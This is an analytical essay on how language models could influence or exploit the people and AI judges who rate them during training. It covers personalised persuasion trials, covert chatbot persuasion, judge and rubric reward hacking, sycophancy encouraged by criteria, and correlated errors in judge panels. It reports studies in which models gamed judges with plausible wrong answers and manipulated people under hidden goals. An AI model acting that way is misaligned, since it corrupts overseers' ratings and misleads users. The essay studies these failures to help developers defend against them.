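- They added the person's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, to the model's instructions.
- They fine-tuned models on earlier persuasive conversations that included these opinions along with nine demographic and political details.
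- They trained a reward model, using the same information, to predict which reply would change the person's opinion most. At each turn, it picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies.

Across all three, personal information added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. An average conversation moved opinion by about 9.4 points, so the information accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect. Other changes usually mattered more:

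| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 points |
| Reward model picks the replies, commercial models | 0.63 points |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.59 points |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.29 points |
| Reward model picks the replies, open models | 2.32 points |
| Newer release of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 points |

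The third method of personalisation is the closest to training on ratings, since a reward model trained on people's reactions selected the replies. But the training reactions came from a large crowd and the test used new people, so the model could not learn about the same few people over time.

### Why the results differ

Some trials find a clear advantage in matching messages to the person. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that messages matched to people's psychological traits worked in marketing, politics and health. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also reports an advantage for political advertisements matched to a person's personality.

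One explanation is that these studies used different information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) recounts Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring a message to a trait should not help if the person does not consider that trait important. Knowing that the baker hates taking risks may help persuade her, even if knowing that she is 43 does not.

The measured benefit of matching a message to a person also depends on the message used for comparison. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that a donation appeal aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse than a generic one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a matched message moves opinion by 11 points, a generic one by 10 and a mismatched one by 7. A trial that compares matched with mismatched messages will find a four-point gap, but knowing the person adds only one point over the generic message. *How will advanced AI systems impact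 democracy?* (2024) notes that targeted messages rarely beat the single message that works best across the whole population.

The models may also have been poor at using the information. According to a University of Oxford (2024) news release about Hackenburg and Margetts's trial, even leading models could not always reproduce the range of opinion within narrow demographic groups. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) say their result might be a lower bound, because they tested only one model and one way of instructing it.

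The most important difference between the studies for rater pools is that some measured whether people's opinions changed, and others measured how persuasive people found a message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats these as separate outcomes, and cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust in it without consistently changing their donations. A rating is closer to an impression of the message than to a change of opinion, so personal information could add more to ratings than the 0.43 points it added to political persuasion.

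### Persuasion that needs no profile

A model can be very persuasive without tailoring its arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. For political issues, they instructed the models to supply information, and the models moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

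Their advantage seems to come from volume. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. The advantage held on all ten political issues and was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, as one would expect if their influence is general.

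This trial also collected scores similar to ratings. Limiting the models lowered participants' scores for the strength of the models' arguments, and for how much participants felt they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. Scores for feeling understood fell by about 7. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A bakery review full of doubtful market statistics might therefore score higher than a short one that points out the missing cancellations, whoever rates them.

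Google DeepMind's trials show why obvious signs of manipulation are a poor measure of influence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering people toward a particular investment. They told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive in another. A third group read cards that argued for one side, without talking to a model.

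In conversations about public policy, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of replies when told to manipulate and 8.8% when not. But how often it changed people's beliefs or actions did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A developer who only counts flattering or manipulative phrases could therefore miss the answers that influence raters most.

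The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the cards were also unusually persuasive. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons combined the experimental conditions, so they show that responses differed by country, but not whether the model's added influence did. Even so, results from British raters may not hold for Indian ones. The trials did not test highly personalised manipulation, so they cannot show how much knowing a person adds to persuasion.

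### Eight weeks with the same chatbot

Most of these trials involve one short conversation, whereas a fixed team may rate the same model for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closer to this. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 American voters first used for four weeks without any attempt at persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

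Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question measure, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert message had little effect partly because it seldom came up. Participants in that group averaged about 65 conversations, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in about two of them. Four in ten people never encountered the message. But scarcity was not the only reason, because even among people who received the message because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their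 opinions moved no further. The weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up in the effect.

This result is mildly reassuring about a model slowly changing its raters' political views through passing remarks. It is much weaker evidence about praise or a confident tone, which can appear in every answer. The average rater in Anthropic's early pool judged nearly 3,000 answers, which is over a thousand times as many chances to influence someone as the two mentions in this trial.

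A model needs to change raters' minds only briefly, because they give their scores soon after reading the answers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials of expert persuaders, the models' effect on political opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but fading over months would hardly protect a rater pool.

### Ratings that rise with familiarity

Long contact could also make raters more generous. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, one had a survey-based profile of the participant, and one had no personal information. With each session, participants rated the chatbot about 0.15 standard deviations higher on competence and 0.12 higher on usefulness. They also felt closer to it. The rise was similar in all three groups,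 so it seems to come from repeated contact rather than from the personal information the chatbot had.

Velez and colleagues saw a similar rise over the first four weeks of their study, before their covert persuasion began. Participants' average rating of their experience with the chatbot rose from 3.75 to 3.90 out of 5, and their trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42. Neither study compared its participants with newcomers who tried the same tasks at the end, so some of the rise may reflect easier tasks or participants who had learned to ask better questions.

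The harm to a rater pool would depend on the type of rating. A rater's fondness for a model, like a rater's harshness, mostly cancels out when the rater compares two of that model's answers, but not in thumbs-up ratings, scores out of ten or comparisons with an unfamiliar model. The wording of the question may also matter. In the five-day study, ratings of the chatbot's usefulness rose over time, while ratings of how appropriate its responses were did not change.

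Ordinary training would not directly reward a model for building this goodwill, because each answer earns credit only for its own rating. But if a fixed team starts rating more generously, the developer may mistake the higher scores for an improvement in the model.

### What changes when the outcome is a rating

None of these persuasion trials trained a model repeatedly on the reactions of the same few people. The closest work is Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026), which tested personalised fine-tuning. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, users preferred answers from models fine-tuned on preference data to answers from a general model or from a model that only had information about the user in its instructions. A person's past choices may therefore be more useful to a model than a description of that person. But this is evidence about pleasing people rather than persuading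 them, and the preferred answers may have been better for them.

The differences between the trials and a rater pool push in both directions:

| Persuasion trials | Rater pools | Likely change in what a model gains from knowing the person |
|---|---|---|
| People report political opinions or make choices | Raters score answers, often on subjects in which they have no stake | Larger, because a score is probably easier to change than a political opinion |
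| The model often argues against the person's view | The model can agree with the rater | Larger, if it can infer what the rater believes |
| The model receives a description of the person | The model may have no clue to who is rating | Smaller, and zero if there is no clue at all |
| The model does not learn from the same person's past reactions | Training may include thousands of ratings from one person | Larger, if the model can recognise that person |
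| Instructions tell the model to persuade | Training has to discover what works | Smaller at first, but uncertain after long training |
| People are free to form an impression | Raters may have criteria and evidence to check | Smaller, if they have enough time to use them |

Some evidence supports the second row. Velez and colleagues took messages that had led to a covert argument and had a model answer them again with instructions to persuade openly. A reward model scored the covert replies higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those in which the open reply mentioned basic income. Training on ratings would therefore tend to discourage open argument against a rater's views. It could still reward agreement, or influence too subtle to annoy raters.

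The last row depends heavily on working conditions, because raters who have only a few minutes per answer, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, can miss errors.

The gain of 0.43 points is a good estimate of how much persuasion personal information added in short political conversations with the models of early 2025. It also suggests that developers should address general influence first where raters are hard to identify. They should not treat it as a limit on rater-specific influence, because no comparable estimate exists for models that can recognise the same raters for months.

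A trial could measure the effect of tailoring by giving raters pairs of equally accurate reviews, one tailored to the rater and one generic. If raters chose the tailored review 55% of the time, about 800 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect the preference. If they chose it 52% of the time, the trial would need about 4,900. Including reviews tailored to somebody else would show whether raters preferred reviews tailored to them or just the style that tailoring produces.

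## Using AI judges in place of people

Replacing people with an AI judge removes the personal details a model could use to tailor its answers, but if one judge gives every score, it also reduces the effective number of raters to one. Pool-specific and rater-specific influence are then the same. The judge stays the same throughout training unless the developer changes it, so the model can learn to tailor its answers to that judge without any clue about who is rating.

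An AI judge can also give far more scores than a person. In one experiment described below, a single judge scored 76,800 answers per training run, while the average rater in Anthropic's early pool made about one-fiftieth as many comparisons.

Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't make up for having only one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

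judge's score = true quality + the judge's biases + random noise

Averaging several of an AI judge's scores for the same answer reduces the noise but leaves the biases. A reward model trained on human ratings is also a single fixed judge, but the developer can change how it scores by collecting ratings from more people. A prompted AI judge has no pool of raters to enlarge.

### Training against one judge

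Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) to solve school mathematics problems. The only reward came from an AI judge that saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and estimated whether the solution was right. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge. The table gives results for the smaller model after 150 training steps.

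| Judge | Size relative to the model | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 3 times | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6 times | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15 times | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 times | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 times | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it, but accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points on average. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge caused that model's lack of progress. The smaller model did not clearly improve with either reward.

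The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong answers at the end. Size alone predicted this poorly, as the three largest judges in the table show. Wang also measured how quickly each judge moved 30% of the way from its initial rate of accepting wrong answers to accepting all of them. On average, this took between 13 and 49 steps, or roughly 800 to 3,200 scored answers.

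Exploitation was easy in this study because the training had no penalty on drift, and the judges had at most 8 billion parameters and gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first. The study shows how a model can exploit a fixed judge, but its figures are not estimates for the much stronger judges now available.

### Which weaknesses a model finds

A weakness in a judge matters only if the model produces answers that exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

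exposure = how often the model produces a pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose an AI judge scores 256 answers per training step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about six undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns fewer than one. The first pattern is more dangerous, even though the judge rejects it more reliably.

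Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 known patterns, such as an answer consisting of a single bracket or a bare claim to be correct. Some judges accepted these patterns even though they had the correct answer to compare with. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 36 main runs against seven judges, and the model exploited a pattern in 12 of them. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six.

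A judge's overall accuracy was also a poor guide to whether the trained model would exploit it. A judge fine-tuned to check answers was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the judge it was fine-tuned from. Yet on hard problems, the trained model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. In two repeated runs, the researchers blocked the pattern the model had exploited first, but it began exploiting another only 10 to 20 steps later than before.

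The model produced these patterns naturally in only 19 of about 175,000 sampled answers, so the researchers added them to its earlier training data. In the three runs without this step, the model exploited no weaknesses. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which weakness a model finds first than about how often it finds any.

Models do not need this kind of help to flatter, since the finished models that Jain and colleagues tested often gave sycophantic advice even without background information. If a judge tends to reward such advice, its exposure will be high from the start. A developer can estimate this exposure before training by sampling the model's answers and checking how often the judge prefers the flattering ones.

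### Rubrics that reward the wrong thing

Many AI judges score an answer against a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT‑4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT‑OSS‑120B) scoring its answers. Three leading models from different companies then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

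The researchers measured how often all three checking models rejected criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. With the weak judge, the share rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. For example, a bakery review might get credit for "explains how cancellations affect profit" by mentioning both cancellations and profit without connecting them. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge, but the mix was nearly the same.

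A stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the criteria. Judges preferred the trained model when they used the criteria and the original model when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Judging criteria can also encourage sycophancy directly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers had a language model write criteria for 20 appealing values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

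For each value, the researchers wrote a second set of criteria that favoured its opposite. They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, each with one set of criteria. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test answers, compared with 36.93% for those trained to show the opposites. The gap averaged 2.95 percentage points and was positive for all 20 values. It had averaged 0.34 points after ten steps and 1.66 after 500, so longer training might have widened it further.

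Emphasising the values added only about two points to the 37.89% that a neutral judge produced. The researchers had also chosen those values because they were likely to cause the problem, while twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can read answers correctly and teach sycophancy just by following its instructions. A developer should check whether an answer that agrees with a false claim would get full marks under the judge's criteria.

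### Traits that pass through scores

A judge's preferences can also reach a model through text that has no visible connection to them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented words or numbers. They made each judge prefer one animal, for example by telling it that it loved elephants, and used its scores to train the model. They blocked the animals' names from the lists and compared each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal.

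In 17 of 48 experimental settings, the model's preference shifted measurably toward the judge's favorite animal, even in some where the model wrote only numbers. The shift disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. Less desirable traits, including a liking for rude or harsh answers, also passed from judge to model through the scores.

The animal effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animals that models chose hardly changed. The judges were also unusual in scoring each list by how likely they would be to write it themselves instead of by its quality. Most judges were copies of the model in training, and the researchers did not detect the effect with judges from the other model family. A judge from a different family may therefore be less likely to pass on hidden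 preferences.

### Whether an exploit works on other judges

A judge from a different model family is less reliable protection against answers that merely look right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it on those judgements. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had not been used in training.

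| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the increase was much smaller for Llama than for the two Qwen judges. The table shows the mildest of three runs. Across all three runs, the panel that required every judge to agree accepted 65% of wrong answers on average.

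Wang found weaker carry-over when a small Llama judge was shown wrong answers from training against Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge had almost no extra success with Llama, while those that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges had some. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, three leading models rejected most of what the weak judge had begun to credit by the end of training.

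These results suggest that a strong second judge can catch answers that exploit a weak one, but that answers good enough to fool a capable judge are more likely to fool others. Exploiting a weak judge resembles pool-specific influence, while fooling a capable one resembles general influence. This explanation is tentative because Wang found that simple arithmetic slips were no more common in the answers that fooled weaker judges.

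### How much evidence a panel provides

If judges share errors, a panel is worth less than its size suggests. Suppose k judges score the same answer, each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average error is:

[k × v + k × (k − 1) × r × v] / k² = v × [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the judges' individual errors, and the second from the errors that pairs of judges share. If n judges made unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges, which is k divided by the same design effect that applies to repeated ratings from one person:

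n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the judges' errors are unrelated, r is 0 and n equals k. If they always make the same errors, r and n are both 1. Adding judges cannot raise n above 1/r. This formula measures shared errors, unlike the effective number of raters, which measures how evenly the raters share the work.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 cases, and Kohli counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth about 2.6 independent ones.

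The panel's majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar data sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong in 51 of the 1,000 cases, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. People's errors overlapped less. Kohli puts the effective number of human raters in the same data at 5.79.

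Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less overlap among ten judges, created by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. The judges chose between pairs of answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. By the formula, the ten judges are equivalent to 3.50 independent ones, or 3.51 before rounding the correlation. Treating the ten votes as independent would underestimate the variance of their average by a factor of 2.85. In up to 28% of the paper's simulated comparisons, this mistake made one system seem significantly better than another when a sounder test found no significant difference.

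The effective number does not measure how often a panel is right, as these results on 400 pairs of answers show:

| Panel | Average accuracy of each judge | Average correlation | Effective number | Correct majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten open judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five open judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

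The three leading judges came from different companies but were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Their majority vote was still the most accurate because each was seldom wrong. For a one-off evaluation, a developer would do better with these three than with the ten weaker judges. In training, however, a model could exploit the errors they share, since none of them would detect those errors.

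### Training against several judges

Researchers had already tried combining reward models for this reason. Two 2023 papers, one by Coste and colleagues and one by Eisenstein and colleagues, studied ensembles, in which several reward models score the same answer and the developer combines their scores. According to Zhou's summary of the results, ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble trained on one rater pool's ratings cannot correct for a taste that the whole pool shares, because every reward model in it can learn that taste.

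Zhou's own experiment with three AI judges was less encouraging. The model earned a reward only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted its answer. By the end of training, the three judges unanimously accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%. A larger Qwen judge not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%. The model's true accuracy did not change. Requiring every judge's approval had rewarded the model for giving wrong answers that all three judges missed.

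If every AI judge on a panel approves a wrong answer, the answer will pass under a majority vote, an average or a unanimity rule. A panel helps only if at least one judge can recognise the error and the voting rule gives that judge enough influence.

Zhou found a more effective remedy for questions with a definite answer. When the judge had to work out and write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%. Merely telling it to recompute the answer had left the share at 72%. Training with rewards from a judge that answered each question independently also prevented the problem from developing.

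Having an AI judge commit to its own answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming test, doing so made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Zhou also limited the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the model could reason at length, it was right on most problems, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points.

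Zhou did not test the method on open-ended writing, but part of a bakery review has a definite answer. A judge could recalculate the forecast from the spreadsheet, including cancellations, before reading the model's review. The judge would still need another way to assess the tone.

### Raters who use AI

Human raters can also come to rely on an AI judge without the developer knowing. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating possible replies, which included marking those that were too sycophantic. If a contractor asks a chatbot to do this, the chatbot's judgment of what is too sycophantic replaces the contractor's.

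A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had fired several of them for using AI in their work. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

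Cox's report is good evidence that this happens, but its sources are internal documents and three contractors who worked for OpenAI, and it gives no estimate of how many ratings came from AI. Even a modest share could matter. The table assumes that everyone in a pool does the same amount of work, but that the same AI supplies some of the ratings. It gives the effective number of raters, counting the AI as one more rater.

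| Share of ratings from the AI | Effective number with 200 people | Effective number with 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 71 | 96 |
| 30% | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When the AI's share is 30%, hiring ten times as many people barely raises the effective number of raters, because that share alone limits it to about 11. The pool would be somewhat more varied if raters used different chatbots, but those chatbots may make many of the same errors, as the leading judges did in Hossain and colleagues' study.

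Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. A few raters who do this independently have little effect on a large pool's average, but many raters who consult the same chatbot all push it in the same direction.

AI use is also hard to detect. According to Cox, reviewers look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and unusually quick work. An internal document tells them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. But most of these signs appear only in written comments, so when a rater just picks the better of two answers, reviewers have little to check besides the time taken.

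A developer could instead include some pairs on which trusted, supervised raters usually disagree with popular chatbots. A rater who nearly always sides with the chatbots on these pairs would deserve a closer look, but shouldn't be dismissed automatically, since some people honestly share a chatbot's preferences. The developer should also record the time spent on each pair and pay enough for raters to read the answers properly.

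## Rotating raters and testing whether the model has adapted to them

Those checks work best on raters who stay, because someone who leaves after rating 30 answers provides little evidence of how they rate. But raters who stay also give the model more chances to learn what they like. So a developer has to decide how long each person should rate one model, and then test whether the model has adapted to them.

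### What a fixed team offers

Training a rater is better value the more ratings they give. Suppose, with invented figures, that training takes four paid hours and a rater then rates ten answers an hour. Training takes up 44% of the rater's paid time if they give 50 ratings, but only 4% if they give 1,000.

New raters can be as consistent as the original ones. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT with new raters from the same vendors as their original contractors. The new raters had not taken the screening test, but they agreed with one another at least as often as the screened contractors did.

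A fixed team can also make comparisons more stable. In Riley and colleagues' English–German data, rankings of translation systems were about twice as stable when the same translator judged every system's version of a document as when the versions could go to different translators.

This benefit comes from keeping the rater the same within each comparison, so the team can change every month as long as each member judges both the old and the new model on the same prompts. If one team rates the old model and a different team rates the new one, their averages can differ even if the model has not changed. If tastes vary as much as they did for branding advice (a standard deviation of 0.2), the averages of two teams of 20 will typically differ by about 6 percentage points for this reason alone.

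When raters have to score answers one at a time, a developer can adjust each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by the spread of their scores. Riley and colleagues recommend this adjustment only weakly, because it helped most in evaluations that didn't follow their other advice.

Riley and colleagues found mixed evidence on how to divide the work among raters. Equal shares made the English–German rankings more stable, but very unequal shares did so for English–Chinese. The English–Chinese translators agreed less about single documents but more about the overall ranking, so any one of them reached much the same result after enough documents. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training. With only six or seven professional translators per language pair, the study is too small to show which division is better. A stable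 ranking can also be wrong, since a rater who is always swayed by charm will produce the same ranking every time.

### What rotation can and cannot do

Rotation limits how many examples the model gets of any one person's taste, and a tactic that works on only one rater stops being rewarded once that rater leaves. Ratings from new people also represent people in general better than more ratings from the same people, as Barreto and colleagues' bound implies.

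But a team's ratings can still affect training after the team has left. If a project has six equal rounds and trains each reward model on everything collected so far, the first team still supplies a sixth of the data in the last round. Keeping those ratings helps because six teams' tastes average out better than one team's. However, if prompts from the first round still contain clues to who rated them, the model can keep learning from the link between prompt and rater.

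Rotation does little to reduce pool-specific influence if every new rater comes from the same vendor and shares the same background, and it does nothing to reduce flattery that nearly everyone enjoys. Earlier work may also affect new raters' judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that workers may move between labelling unsafe content and comparing answers for the same vendor, so strain from the first job could affect the second.

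### Inspectors who return

Factory auditors are roughly analogous to raters, because they also judge parties that want a good report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the group that kept this system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit.

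At least on paper, Gujarat already required rotation, barring an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it limited each audit team to 15 plants a year. Neither rule had prevented widespread false reporting.

The trial covered 473 plants and changed several things at once for about half of them. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants also cut their pollution.

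Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems and found that the same people reported more honestly under the improved one. The trial cannot show which change mattered most, and the researchers argue that the changes support one another. For instance, random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

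Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, looked more directly at familiarity, using nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams found 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had audited that supplier before, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between suppliers and for the usual fall in violations from one audit to the next.

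Teams with more training and experience reported more violations. Each additional course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more violations, so two courses roughly offset the decrease associated with a returning auditor. Short and colleagues did not assign auditors at random or know how many violations each factory really had, so these associations don't prove causation.

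Neither study is about rating text, and a model does not hire or pay its raters. But the second study suggests distinguishing experience in the job, which seems to help, from long familiarity with whoever is being inspected. A developer or vendor with several models could keep trained raters and move them between models.

### A trained core with rotating checks

A developer can combine the two approaches. Suppose 60 trained raters supply 80% of the ratings in equal parts, and 240 short-term raters supply the other 20%. The effective number of raters is then about 92. The core provides skill and continuity, and the short-term raters provide a regular comparison. Four rules would make this safer:

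- **Cap each person's share.** If nobody supplies more than a fraction c of the ratings, the effective number is at least 1/c. A cap of 2% guarantees at least 50, however unevenly people work below it.
- **Assign prompts at random among qualified raters.** This weakens the link between a topic or a week and a particular person. It also stops raters from choosing the easiest or most enjoyable prompts.
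- **Hide raters' identities from both models.** Only the developer needs each rater's code, to apply the cap and run the tests below.
- **Keep some raters out of training altogether.** The developer should choose them at random from the recruits before training begins, so that the two groups differ only by chance.

### Comparing training raters with held-out raters

Testing a model with raters who did not help train it can show whether it has learned to please its training raters more than other people. Geva and colleagues similarly recommended that researchers have different people write the training and test examples.

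InstructGPT's held-out raters preferred it to GPT‑3 about as often as its training raters did. This is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass. Raters chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT‑3 85% of the time. With an improvement that large, both groups would strongly prefer InstructGPT even if it had picked up a few habits that only the training raters liked.

The reward models gave a more sensitive result. In Ouyang and colleagues' five-group test, repeated with three random starting points, the reward models were 2.8 percentage points less accurate for held-out raters than for the raters they had learned from. This gap exceeds the margins of error (0.9 and 0.4 points), so the reward models had apparently learned a little that was specific to their own raters.

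A better test would compare the new model with the version from just before training on the ratings. Training raters and held-out raters would both see the two versions' answers side by side. If training raters chose the new version 65% of the time and held-out raters only 60%, the five-point gap would suggest the model had adapted to its training raters.

Held-out raters from the same vendor can reveal whether the model has adapted to individual raters, but they may share the tastes of the vendor's whole workforce. A second held-out group from elsewhere could also reveal adaptation to those shared tastes. If this group's ratings differ from the original raters', the difference is harder to interpret, because outsiders may have good reasons to want something different.

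The test cannot detect general influence. None of the people in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment had supplied training data, yet they accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained. The test can also miss flattery aimed at a recognisable type of person, since the held-out group may include people of that type. If training raters normally converse with the model, they should also do so in the test, or the model will lack the clues that trigger special treatment.

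### How many ratings the comparison needs

To detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about this many independent ratings:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Comparing 65% with 60% requires about 1,470 ratings per group.

Ratings from the same person are not independent, so the developer must multiply this sample size by the design effect. If each rater gives 50 ratings and the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 49, or 3.45. Each group then needs about 5,060 ratings from roughly 101 people.

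| Ratings per person | Ratings needed in each group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| 10 | 2,130 | 213 |
| 50 | 5,060 | 101 |
| 200 | 16,070 | 80 |

Reliably detecting a five-point gap between two groups of raters takes at least 74 people per group, however many ratings each person gives. With two groups of 40, each about the size of InstructGPT's team, the smallest gap that can be reliably detected is about seven points, even with unlimited ratings.

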